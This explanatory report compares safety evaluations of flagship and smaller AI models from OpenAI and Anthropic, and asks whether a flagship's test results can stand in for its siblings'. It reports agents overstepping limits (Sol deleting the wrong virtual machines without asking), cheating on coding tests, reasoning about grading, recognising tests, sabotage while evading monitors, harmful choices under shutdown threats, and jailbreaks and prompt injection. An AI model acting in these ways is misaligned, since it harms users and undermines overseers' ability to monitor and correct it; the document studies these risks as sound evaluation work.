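| Designing DNA that binds better than a free tool's designs | 13.7% | 90% |

OpenAI concluded that none of the three models needed a Critical rating. It explained why Sol's cybersecurity result covered the other two models, but gave no such explanation for biology, where it presumably had the same argument in mind. But Terra scored highest of the three on one of the four biology tests for the High rating. That test covers tacit laboratory knowledge, which people usually pick up only by doing the work.

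Terra's 84.1% on that test is weak evidence that it knows more than Sol. The test has only 60 questions, so a score near 84% has a standard error of about five percentage points. OpenAI also counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating what the models know. This adjustment raised GPT-5.4 Thinking's score from 65% to 83.8%. A model that refuses more questions can therefore score higher without knowing more biology. OpenAI also thinks the test may be saturated, meaning that it no longer separates strong models from one another.

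### Where the scores follow size

The table shows results from the GPT-5.6 card. Higher scores are better throughout. A dash marks a score that OpenAI published only as a chart. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it disobey its user.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzles | 96.7% | – | – | Sol, Terra, Luna |
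| Factual accuracy in conversations where users had reported errors | – | – | – | Larger models tended to do better |
| Leaving the user's data intact during coding tasks | 83% | 81% | 73% | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Leaving the data intact and completing the task | 44% | 37% | 32% | Sol, Terra, Luna |
| Resisting prompt injection in search and function calls | 91.0% | 94.6% | 89.7% | Terra, Sol, Luna |
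| Safe answers to severe biology requests | 94.3% | 95.0% | 94.6% | Terra, Luna, Sol |
| Safe replies in simulated conversations about self-harm | 85.6% | 94.7% | 90.5% | Terra, Luna, Sol |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | – | 84.1% | – | Terra highest |

A model's size is a good guide to how it does on tests that depend on skill, but a poor guide to its refusals and resistance to manipulation. Avoiding data loss takes skill as well as care, because a model has to keep track of which files the user has changed, and a more capable model is probably better at that. In the self-harm conversations, though, the flagship gave unsafe replies almost three times as often as Terra.

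Terra also did better than Sol in seven of the eight categories of forbidden content that OpenAI tested. The exception was gore, where Sol answered safely 70.8% of the time, Terra 60.0% and Luna 58.5%. A developer that relied on Sol's scores would have underestimated how safely Terra handles self-harm and overestimated how safely it handles gore.

Some of these gaps are probably noise. OpenAI doesn't say how many cases most of the tests contain, but it is possible to work out how many it would take for a gap to stand out. If two models succeed in shares *p* and *q* of *n* independent cases each, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when

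n > 3.84 · [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The required *n* is about 7,900 for Terra's lead over Sol on severe biology requests, 4,000 for Sol's lead over Luna on prompt injection, and 2,800 for Sol's lead over Terra in leaving data intact. These three gaps could easily be chance. Three other gaps are more likely to be real because they require fewer cases. Terra's lead over Sol on prompt injection would need about 390, Sol's ten-point lead over Luna in leaving data intact about 130, and Terra's lead on self-harm about 80. However, replies within one conversation are not independent, so the self-harm test would need more than 80 replies. Comparing the models case by case on the same prompts could reduce all of these numbers.

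Some of the forbidden-content test sets appear to be small. Every model's score in the extremism category is consistent with a set of 53 prompts, and if that is the size, Terra's lead of 1.9 percentage points over Sol comes from a single answer. Terra's wins in seven of the eight categories are slightly stronger evidence together than separately. If each category were a coin toss, a split at least that lopsided, in either model's favor, would happen about 7% of the time.

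The prompt-injection scores are also limited because they come from known attacks. In August, OpenAI added tests with GPT-Red, a model it had trained to discover new attacks and exploit a target's particular weaknesses. A sibling that resists known attacks better than its flagship won't necessarily resist such an attacker better.

### Tests that only Sol took

OpenAI ran many of its most realistic behaviour tests on Sol alone. These included deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with the new model. Besides forecasting forbidden content, OpenAI used this method to look for deception in ChatGPT conversations and for model misbehaviour in its own staff's coding work.

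The coding simulation suggested that Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, although the rate remained low. OpenAI saw a similar increase in these actions during internal use. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

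OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at high reasoning effort is partly responsible. Terra and Luna may have the same problem if OpenAI trained them in a similar way, or a milder one if they give up sooner, but Sol's results can't show whether either is true.

Two other sets of tests covered only Sol. One measured monitorability, which is how well another model can detect misbehaviour by reading the tested model's written reasoning. Sol was about as easy to monitor as GPT-5.5. The other tested for metagaming, OpenAI's term for when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored instead of only about the task. Sol did this more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, particularly when it was given impossible coding tasks. It did so very rarely in the deployment simulations.

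The outside evaluations of capability and behaviour that OpenAI summarizes also concern Sol. SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, Irregular tested its hacking ability, and Apollo Research tested its tendency to scheme. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking, alignment and monitorability. METR estimated how long a software task Sol can complete on its own, but did not consider the estimate robust because it caught Sol cheating so often. By the ceiling argument, the results on biology and hacking may set upper limits for Terra and Luna, but METR's finding on cheating does not.

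OpenAI ran one test of visible reasoning on both Sol and Terra, but not on Luna. The test measures controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words. A low score is better because a model that can control its reasoning might also be able to hide misbehaviour from a monitor.

When its reasoning was about 5,000 tokens long, Sol followed such instructions 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Terra's score was low, like those of the earlier models. Because controllability is an ability, Sol's result would have been a correct upper limit for Terra, but it would also have wrongly suggested that Terra shared the increase. OpenAI did not know what had caused the increase in Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra,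 can control its reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

### Different safeguards for different siblings

OpenAI trained Sol, Terra and Luna to refuse dangerous requests, and the same two-stage monitor scans their conversations. A fast classifier first picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether to block the answer.

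Sol and Terra also have classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity. OpenAI trains these separately for each model because their activity patterns differ, so a good result for Sol's classifier is not evidence that Terra's works equally well.

Luna's monitor also has fewer chances to flag a dangerous conversation. For Sol and Terra, the first stage uses classifiers based on internal activity as well as an updated version of the classifiers from earlier models, and a flag from either kind sends the conversation to the second stage. Luna has only the updated version of the earlier classifiers. OpenAI reports that the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in its biology test and 80.6% in its cybersecurity test, but does not break these figures down by model.

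OpenAI says the safeguards differ because it matches them to what each model can do. That seems sensible if Luna can do less harm, but it makes Sol's safeguard results harder to apply to Luna, as the search for universal jailbreaks illustrates. With blocking switched off, the best jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search barely reduced Sol's hacking ability. Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks in the CyberGym test with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first, and not at all after OpenAI strengthened them. OpenAI gives no corresponding figures for Terra or Luna.

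Even the results for Sol may soon be out of date. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests of the GPT-5.6 safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected to find more. A fix that works with one sibling's safeguards still has to be checked with another's.

### The August update

On 6 August, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT and kept the July versions in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. It did not release a new Terra. OpenAI again rated both August models High in biology and cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement.

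The evidence for rating Luna High in cybersecurity was mixed. Luna scored above the threshold on the capture-the-flag puzzles but below it on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. In simulated networks, Luna completed 8 of 13 attack scenarios at least once in sixteen attempts, while Sol completed 10 of 12. Luna failed three scenarios that Sol passed, including one that required evading security software. OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating, but it cautiously kept Luna at High.

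OpenAI's grounds for ruling out Critical were more indirect. It placed the August Luna below Critical in cybersecurity because its measured abilities were similar to those of the July Luna. It had ruled out Critical for the July Luna because that model was weaker than the July Sol, which had failed to produce a complete attack in VulnLMP. Each step is plausible, but OpenAI reports no VulnLMP result for either version of Luna. Small gains could also add up to a large one if OpenAI kept comparing each new model only with the last.

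OpenAI ran no new tests for AI self-improvement. It reasoned that the August Sol performed similarly to the July Sol on several general tests of intelligence, and gave no separate argument for Luna.

Readers can also use the two cards to check whether a known difference between siblings predicts a later one. The table gives the share of Sol's and Luna's answers that were safe each month.

| Test | Sol, July | Luna, July | Sol, August | Luna, August |
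|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests | 94.3% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| Cybersecurity requests from real use | 98.1% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Artificial cybersecurity requests | 99.8% | 100% | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Gore | 70.8% | 58.5% | 76.5% | 86.5% |
| Simulated conversations about self-harm | 85.6% | 90.5% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The order of Sol and Luna reversed on three of the five tests. On gore, Luna went from 12 points behind Sol to 10 points ahead. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, and the others may be partly due to OpenAI running the August safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning settings. Even so, a developer that had measured the gap between flagship and sibling in July could not have used it to correct the flagship's score in August.

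### Which releases need testing

The Preparedness Framework does not require a full set of tests for every release. The April 2025 version, which OpenAI was still using for GPT-5.6, covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks an existing safeguards report doesn't address. Its examples include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally, but they include incremental updates and distilled models only if their capabilities have increased by an unexpectedly large amount.

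A distilled sibling with unremarkable abilities may therefore need no new assessment. But OpenAI has to run some tests to find out whether the sibling's abilities are unremarkable, much as Google screens new model versions with general benchmarks. The existing safeguards report must also apply to the sibling. A report on Sol's safeguards would not automatically cover Luna, because Luna lacks some of them.

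The same problem can arise with a stronger version of a tested model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro earlier in 2026, the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, and critics objected that the Pro version had no card. OpenAI described the next Pro version, GPT-5.5 Pro, as the same model at a different setting. If two versions have the same weights, tests of one are a reasonable but imperfect guide to the other's refusals and tendencies. They are a worse guide to the other's maximum capability, because additional computation might allow it to reach a threshold that the tested version did not.

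OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.4 Thinking High in cybersecurity, so Pro, the stronger version, was at least High too. The open question was whether Pro reached Critical. The ceiling argument doesn't settle this because it only supports inferences from a stronger model to a weaker one.

Results for GPT-5.5 Pro give some idea of how much the setting matters. On the DNA design test, OpenAI reports 16.5% for GPT-5.5 Pro, 13.8% for ordinary GPT-5.5, and 13.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the next flagship. On protein binding, Pro scored 0.0% and the ordinary version 0.4%. All these scores are so far below the thresholds of 90% and 30% that relying on the ordinary version would have led to the right conclusion, but the gap would matter much more for a model just below a threshold.

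### GPT-6 and a flagship at Critical

GPT-6 Astra, the flagship, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, so OpenAI could no longer use the flagship's results to rule out that level for the smaller models. Franzen describes GPT-6 Sol and Luna as less powerful than Astra, but that alone does not show that they are below Critical.

OpenAI added Sol and Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on 22 September. It had updated some of its alignment tests by then and also included Astra's results on the new versions, which is fairer than comparing the siblings' new scores with Astra's old ones. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, which collects its system cards, lists further updates for both siblings in October.

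OpenAI has also begun to report more tests of how its smaller models behave. It tested whether GPT-6.1 Terra respects warnings and automatic reviews, avoids deceiving users, and leaves a planted shortcut alone when struggling with an ExploitGym problem. In July, most of the comparable evidence was about Sol.

Some outside testing still focuses on flagships. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, covers those two models and GPT-5.6 Sol, all flagships at release. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards and tested them on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in, so their results set no upper limit on what GPT-6.2 Sol could do on that network.

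## Anthropic's separate assessments of its smaller models

Anthropic publishes system cards for its smaller models, and these cards mostly report tests of those models. It sells its Claude models in classes of increasing ability and price: Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and, since 2026, a class above Opus that it calls Mythos or Fable, depending on the safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025. According to *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, the model had a statistically significantly lower rate of misaligned behaviour than both Sonnet 4.5, the flagship at the time, and the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic also judged that it posed only limited weapons risks, and released it with lighter protections than the two larger models.

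### Ruling out ASL-3 for Haiku 4.5

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's counterpart to Google's and OpenAI's frameworks. In 2025 it assigned each model an AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level had a standard, a set of safety and security measures, and the standards were stricter for more dangerous models. In biology, the concern at ASL-3 was a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological weapons. In autonomy, the concern was a model that could carry out a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours.

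Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 were both under ASL-3, so their results could not show that Haiku 4.5 belonged under ASL-2. Anthropic instead compared Haiku 4.5 with an older model, Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May 2025. This comparison applies the ceiling argument with Sonnet 4 as the ceiling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Haiku 4.5 gives the scores.

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 |
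|---|---|---|
| Questions about laboratory protocols | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reading scientific figures | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Virology questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| First long virology task | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Second long virology task | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Hard software tasks | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Hacking puzzles solved at least once in 30 attempts | 15 of 32 | 22 of 32 |

Haiku scored slightly higher than Sonnet 4.5, an ASL-3 model, on the hardest part of another biology test, which was about evading the safety screening of DNA orders. Because the results were mixed, Anthropic relied on the overall pattern. For example, Haiku's lead on the first virology task came mainly from designing genetic sequences, but it did badly at the same skill in the second task. Anthropic's judgement is reasonable, though less secure than it would be if Haiku had been weaker on every test.

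The autonomy result is also less clear-cut than Anthropic's phrase "well below" suggests. With only 45 problems, the standard error could be as much as seven percentage points, which would put Haiku about two standard errors below the 50% threshold.

Anthropic tried to measure the most that Haiku could do. It tested several versions, including "helpful-only" ones that lack the usual tendency to refuse, and reported results from the version that scored highest on most tests. But it ran fewer tests than it had for its frontier models.

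| Area | What Anthropic ran on Haiku 4.5 | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Automated tests for ASL-3 and ASL-4 | Trials with human participants, expert red-teaming, some tests that no longer separate models |
| Cybersecurity, which had no formal threshold | Some of its usual tests | The rest |
| Sabotage | One test of doing a harmful side task unnoticed | The rest of the set |
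| Alignment | Automated audits, a review of behaviour during training | A study of the model's internal activity |
| Outside testing | A prompt-injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | Pre-release tests by government partners |

Leaving out the experts probably mattered most. When Google later tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, some experts extracted usable weapons information from it even though its average scores were modest. Automated tests alone could miss that risk.

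### The automated alignment audit

Anthropic's finding that Haiku behaved better than its siblings came from an automated audit in which one model investigated another. The auditor, Sonnet 4.5, could write the target's standing instructions, play the user, and invent tools and their results. If one approach failed, it could rewind the conversation and try another. For example, it might put the target in charge of a company's email and plant evidence of fraud to see what the target did.

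Sonnet 4.5 then graded 830 transcripts from 0 to 100 on many behaviours, such as deceiving users, cooperating with terrorism and trying to avoid being shut down. Anthropic averaged each score over all the scenarios, including ones where the behaviour was unlikely to come up. The averages are therefore useful for comparing models but don't show how often a model would misbehave in real use. Sonnet 4.5 was also grading itself, and any blind spot it shared with Haiku would have made both look better.

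Haiku scored slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 on overall misaligned behaviour, with no large difference on any single measure. But in about 75 transcripts (9%), it openly speculated that it was being tested. It did so somewhat more often than Sonnet 4.5 and more than three times as often as Opus 4.1, even though Anthropic had filtered the scenarios for realism. Without the filter, the rate was more than seven times that of Opus 4.1.

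Some of Haiku's lead over Opus 4.1 may therefore reflect a better ability to recognize tests. Anthropic was more cautious in the card than in its launch announcement, and wrote that it was not confident in fine comparisons with Sonnet 4.5. Statistical significance accounts only for chance variation between transcripts, but evaluation awareness would bias the result however many transcripts Anthropic collected.

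Haiku's awareness of being tested was a bigger problem in another set of tests, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It behaved almost perfectly, but it voiced suspicion so often that Anthropic did not trust the result as evidence of safety or publish it in full.

Anthropic still thought it very unlikely that Haiku's awareness of being tested was hiding urgent problems. It gave three reasons: Haiku's more limited ability, encouraging results from a study of Sonnet 4.5's internal activity, and Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in use. With the last two, Anthropic used a larger model's results to support a conclusion about a smaller one's tendencies, and did so where the direct tests were weakest. This inference assumes that the two models are alike internally, and similar scores on tests that both models often recognised as tests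 are poor evidence for that.

### Where Haiku 4.5 did worse

The other results in the card are mixed. In the table, "cheating" means passing a programming test without solving the problem, for example by writing the expected answers into the code.

| Measure | Better | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to harmful requests | Higher | 99.38% | 99.29% | 98.76% |
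| Cheating on problems that had tempted earlier models | Lower | 6% | 1% | 14% |
| Cheating on impossible problems | Lower | 30% | 53% | 80% |
| Lopsided answers to opposing political requests | Lower | 10% | 3.3% | 14% |
| Accuracy on a social-bias test when the text gives the answer | Higher | 71.2% | 82.2% | 90.7% |
| Prompt injections resisted in computer use, model alone | Higher | 72.2% | 78.0% | – |
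| Prompt injections resisted in computer use, with classifiers | Higher | 92.4% | 82.6% | – |

Haiku and Sonnet 4.5 cheated at about the same rate on average across all the cheating tests, but individual tests showed large differences in both directions. When Anthropic told the models not to cheat on the impossible problems, Sonnet's rate fell from 53% to 20%, but Haiku's fell only from 30% to 23%.

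The prompt-injection results show how much a model's safety can depend on the software around it. On its own, Haiku was easier to attack than Sonnet. Classifiers cut successful attacks by nearly three quarters for Haiku but only about a fifth for Sonnet, which left Sonnet easier to attack. Anthropic also changed the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming tool, which raised Haiku's refusal rate for malicious requests from 96.3% to 99.2%, while Sonnet's fell from 96.7% to 95.5%. The differences are small, but a developer who tested the change on one model and assumed the other would move in the same direction would have been wrong.

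### Training on other models' text

Anthropic does not call any of these models distilled when it describes their training. It lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for its 2026 models, but it does so for Mythos 5 as well as the smaller ones, so the phrase doesn't show which models, if any, were distilled from a flagship.

According to the Haiku 4.5 card, which is more specific, both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 learned from some reasoning text written by previous models in the earlier stages of training. This is distillation in the broad sense of fine-tuning on a teacher's text. But Anthropic does not name the teachers or give the amount of text, and nothing suggests that Sonnet 4.5 was a teacher for Haiku 4.5.

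Sharing some teachers might help explain why the two models behaved so similarly. It is less likely to explain Haiku's evaluation awareness, which emerged in the later stages of training. As with OpenAI's models, the comparison can't show whether distillation caused any of the differences between siblings.

### The 2026 policy for models below the frontier

Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, and according to Rathod (2026) it kept the ASL terms as names for groups of protective measures. The 2026 cards use separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches CB-1 if a person with only basic technical training could get substantial help from it in making a known type of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons of these types. Another threshold covers models that could replace large groups of leading researchers or greatly speed up their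 work. Anthropic also estimates alignment risk, the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting in ways the company did not intend.

Anthropic also evaluates models below the frontier against the policy's thresholds before release, but accepts weaker evidence for them. It may decide whether a model reaches the higher thresholds by comparing it with a stronger one, and it may use automated tests alone. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) focuses its alignment risk argument on Mythos 5 and a second model, and covers the others in about a page. The table draws mainly on the card summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026).

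| Model | Measured on the model itself | Argued from a more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Alignment, honesty, refusals, prompt injection, automated AI-research tests | Below the AI-research threshold, because Mythos 5 is |
| Opus 5 (July) | Alignment, prompt injection, automated weapons tests | Below CB-2, because Mythos 5 is; alignment risk, partly from Fable 5's |
| Sonnet 5.5 (September) | Alignment, honesty, hidden sabotage, three weapons tests | Below CB-2 and the AI-research threshold, because Opus 5.5 is |
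| Haiku 5.5 (October) | Refusals, prompt injection, hidden sabotage, four weapons tests | Below CB-2 and the AI-research threshold, because Opus 5.5 and other stronger models are |

Anthropic treats all four models as CB-1 as a precaution. It did so for Opus 5 because the model was broadly more capable than earlier ones that Anthropic had already treated as CB-1.

### Sonnet 5 and Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 reports that the model does not advance the company's capability frontier and poses very low alignment risk, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". Yet Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, on most alignment measures. The risk probably rose because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Ability also matters in the August risk report, where the first claim in Anthropic's case is that its models are unlikely to be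 good at acting covertly.

Sonnet 5 also did worse than recent Opus and Mythos models on alignment, whereas Haiku 4.5 had matched or beaten its larger siblings. But on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will say something it believes is false, Sonnet 5 lied 3.1% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic found Opus 5 better aligned than its more capable sibling, Mythos 5, with very few exceptions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 nevertheless assesses alignment risk by comparison with Fable 5, whose risk was rated very low, and reports that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. If the rating for Fable 5 was wrong, the rating for Opus 5 could be wrong too. In August, after incidents in cybersecurity testing, Anthropic became less certain about its models' behaviour and raised its general estimate of alignment risk from very low to low.

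The comparison is harder to defend for weapons, because Opus 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5, the model that served as its ceiling, on two tests. Opus 5 scored 42.4% to Mythos 5's 40.4% on protein design, and 48.0% to 48.2% on ranking candidate proteins for laboratory testing. Anthropic said that other evidence showed Mythos 5 to be stronger in this field, and gave Opus 5 the lighter biology safeguards of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Training may explain such a gap. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's relative weakness at cyber attacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoiding relevant training. If so, a sibling can be close to the flagship in general ability and still be well behind it in a dangerous field, but only tests in that field can show this.

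Opus 5 was also harder to attack. On a newer prompt-injection benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against it 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna scored 20.0%, 30.4% and 43.9%, although Terra had beaten Sol on OpenAI's own test.)

### Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so a test of the underlying model's abilities applies to both. Safeguard test results do not transfer in the same way, because Fable 5 has extra classifiers that screen for cyber attacks, dangerous biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model.

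Anthropic relied partly on another model to test Fable's cyber classifiers. Outside testers mostly attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards. One group found a way to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, and adapting the method to the launch version took five days. Another group could not complete any of its tasks. These results are useful evidence about the classifiers, but a more capable model might finish an attack in fewer steps and give the classifiers less to detect. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 itself, and its automated attacker completed 5% of tasks, compared with a majority on Opus 4.8 with that model's ordinary safeguards.

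### Sonnet 5.5

By September, Sonnet 5.5 had scored 167.93 on Anthropic's index of general capability, close to the 169.12 scored by the company's flagship, Opus 5.5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5*, reports that the cheaper model beat the flagship on an agentic coding test. Coding matters for AI research, and Anthropic had argued that Sonnet 5.5 was below the AI research threshold because Opus 5.5 was.

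That argument still holds because Opus 5.5 was far from the threshold. It scored 55.8% on a set of real engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had solved, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. Sonnet 5.5 could be somewhat better than Opus 5.5 at such work and still be well short of the threshold.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) reports that direct testing found cyber abilities comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic therefore gave the model cyber safeguards like those of its most capable models, which no earlier Sonnet had at launch. Safeguards chosen by size class would have been too light for Sonnet 5.5.

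Sonnet 5.5 misled users less than Sonnet 5 on seven of eight measures in about 4,100 simulated sessions. It also answered more factual questions correctly, but it gave slightly more wrong answers and did worse on the MASK honesty test. Compared with the flagship, Opus 5.5, it did better on MASK but worse on most of the eight measures of misleading behaviour. Using the flagship's results to predict Sonnet 5.5's honesty would therefore have underestimated it on MASK and overestimated it on most measures in the simulated sessions.

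Sonnet 5.5 was also better at sabotage than Sonnet 5, but worse than Opus 5.5, when a monitor could not read its reasoning. It almost never succeeded when the monitor could.

### Haiku 5.5

Anthropic released its newest Haiku model, Claude Haiku 5.5, in October 2026. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) puts its average running cost at around 75% less than Haiku 4.5's. Anthropic now treats even this class of model as CB-1. As with Haiku 4.5, it used only automated tests for chemical and biological weapons.

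The ceiling argument is much safer for Haiku 5.5 than for Sonnet 5.5. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports that in an evaluation of multi-stage cyber operations, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of the challenges and Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1%, while a pre-release version of Haiku 5.5 managed only 3.3%. Haiku 5.5 accordingly has lighter cyber safeguards than Sonnet 5.5. However, in one part of one biology test, it beat Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences, though it struggled to use the predictions to design new sequences.

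Anthropic's rankings for new weapons are harder to reconcile. It placed Haiku 5.5 below Opus 5 but "well below" Sonnet 5.5, which suggests that Sonnet 5.5 is more capable than Opus 5. Yet in the Sonnet 5.5 summary, Anthropic rated that model as similar to or below Opus 5. Anthropic puts all these models below CB-2, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion, but it shows how approximate the comparisons are.

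Anthropic did not extend the ceiling argument to alignment. It noted that a less capable model can still pose alignment risk, and it tested Haiku 5.5 for hidden sabotage. When the monitor could not see its reasoning, Haiku succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5. Haiku's rate was low partly because it often declined to try, so the figure reflects tendency as well as ability.

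Refusal rates did not track capability either. As a coding agent, Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful requests, compared with 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5, 81.0% for Opus 5.5 and 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. The flagship was more resistant to prompt injection. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 7.1% of cases against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5. The attacker succeeded in 83.2% of cases against Haiku 4.5, although a year earlier that model had some of the best results on an older Gray Swan benchmark.

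In long conversations where a simulated user steers towards harm, the largest and smallest models of the 5.5 family changed in opposite directions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 improved on surveillance and influence operations but did worse on weapons when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt.

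## Research comparing large and small models of the same family

If behaviour changed regularly with size, a developer could test its flagship and adjust the result for a smaller sibling. Researchers outside the large developers have looked for such regularities by giving the same tests to models of several sizes. They have found a few monotone patterns, in which every step up in size moves the score in the same direction, but also families in which the order is reversed or irregular.

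Most of these researchers tested the models as released, so their results are evidence about siblings in general and do not isolate the effect of distillation.

### Harmful choices by AI agents

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an outside audit of current commercial siblings. It simulates 35 office jobs in seven industries. In each job, the model does a few easy tasks with email and other tools. During these tasks it encounters a threat, such as a plan to shut it down, and an opportunity to respond harmfully, such as by sabotaging a colleague's work. Each model did every job 25 times, for 875 runs per model, and another model judged whether it had taken the harmful option. The researchers then repeated the test with the threat or the opportunity removed.

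| Model | Threat and opportunity | Opportunity only | Threat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5% | 8.9% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3% | 18.1% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 20.2% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 35.1% | 14.1% |

In the GPT-5.4 family the order is monotone, and the smallest model behaved worst. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety scales with size within a family. Their own Gemini results point the other way, although that comparison is less clean because 3.1 Pro is a newer release than 3 Flash. Generation seems to matter at least as much as size. GPT-5.5 misbehaved in 4.2% of runs, 8 points less than GPT-5.4, whereas GPT-5.4 and nano were only 6 points apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 7.0% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 0.2%. (The benchmark included no Haiku model.)

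Some of the gaps are also small for the number of runs. Distinguishing GPT-5.4 from mini at the usual 5% level would take about 2,700 independent runs of each model, three times the actual number. Detecting the gap between GPT-5.4 and nano would take only about 280, and the Gemini gap about 330. But 25 runs of the same scenario are not independent, so even these two gaps are less certain than they look.

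The results with one element removed suggest that the small GPT models failed differently from the large one. Adding a threat to the opportunity raised GPT-5.4's rate but not mini's or nano's. Mini and nano also showed the least understanding of the situation in their written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues treat harm done with full understanding as a failure of values, and harm done with partial understanding as a possible gap in ability. A small sibling may therefore have a higher rate than its flagship partly because it takes harmful actions without fully understanding the situation.

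Other tests of agents give little reason to expect siblings to behave alike. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) measured how often models running simulated businesses sent emails that proposed collusion, made false claims or manipulated the recipient. The standard deviation of these rates was about 10 percentage points among models from the same developer, but 2.2 points among the developers' averages. If the developer made no difference, averages of five models would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points (10 divided by √5), so knowing a model's developer did not help predict its rate. However, the families mixed sizes and generations, and some models sent very few emails.

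The two gpt-oss models are a better-matched pair, because OpenAI released them on the same day. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) had the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions approve or decline 50 cases, and their usual decisions differed in 15. The smaller model approved 34% of the cases and the larger one 12%. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that the larger of two siblings tended to follow the majority more in groups of interacting models, but the difference was pronounced in only one of three families.

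### When a model is too weak to misbehave

A small model can also get a good score because it cannot carry out the misbehaviour. Suppose evaluators give a sibling 1,000 chances to do something forbidden, such as copying files out of a locked-down computer. It succeeds in 20 runs, or 2%. But in only 100 of the runs, or 10%, is it competent enough to try. Among competent runs, the rate is

20 / 100 = 20%

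If *o* is the observed rate and *c* is the share of competent runs, the rate among competent runs is *o* / *c*. If the flagship is competent in 90% of its runs and takes the forbidden action in 9% of all runs, its rate among competent runs is 10%. The flagship then looks four and a half times as dangerous as the sibling on raw scores (9% versus 2%), but it misbehaves half as often when it is able to (10% versus 20%).

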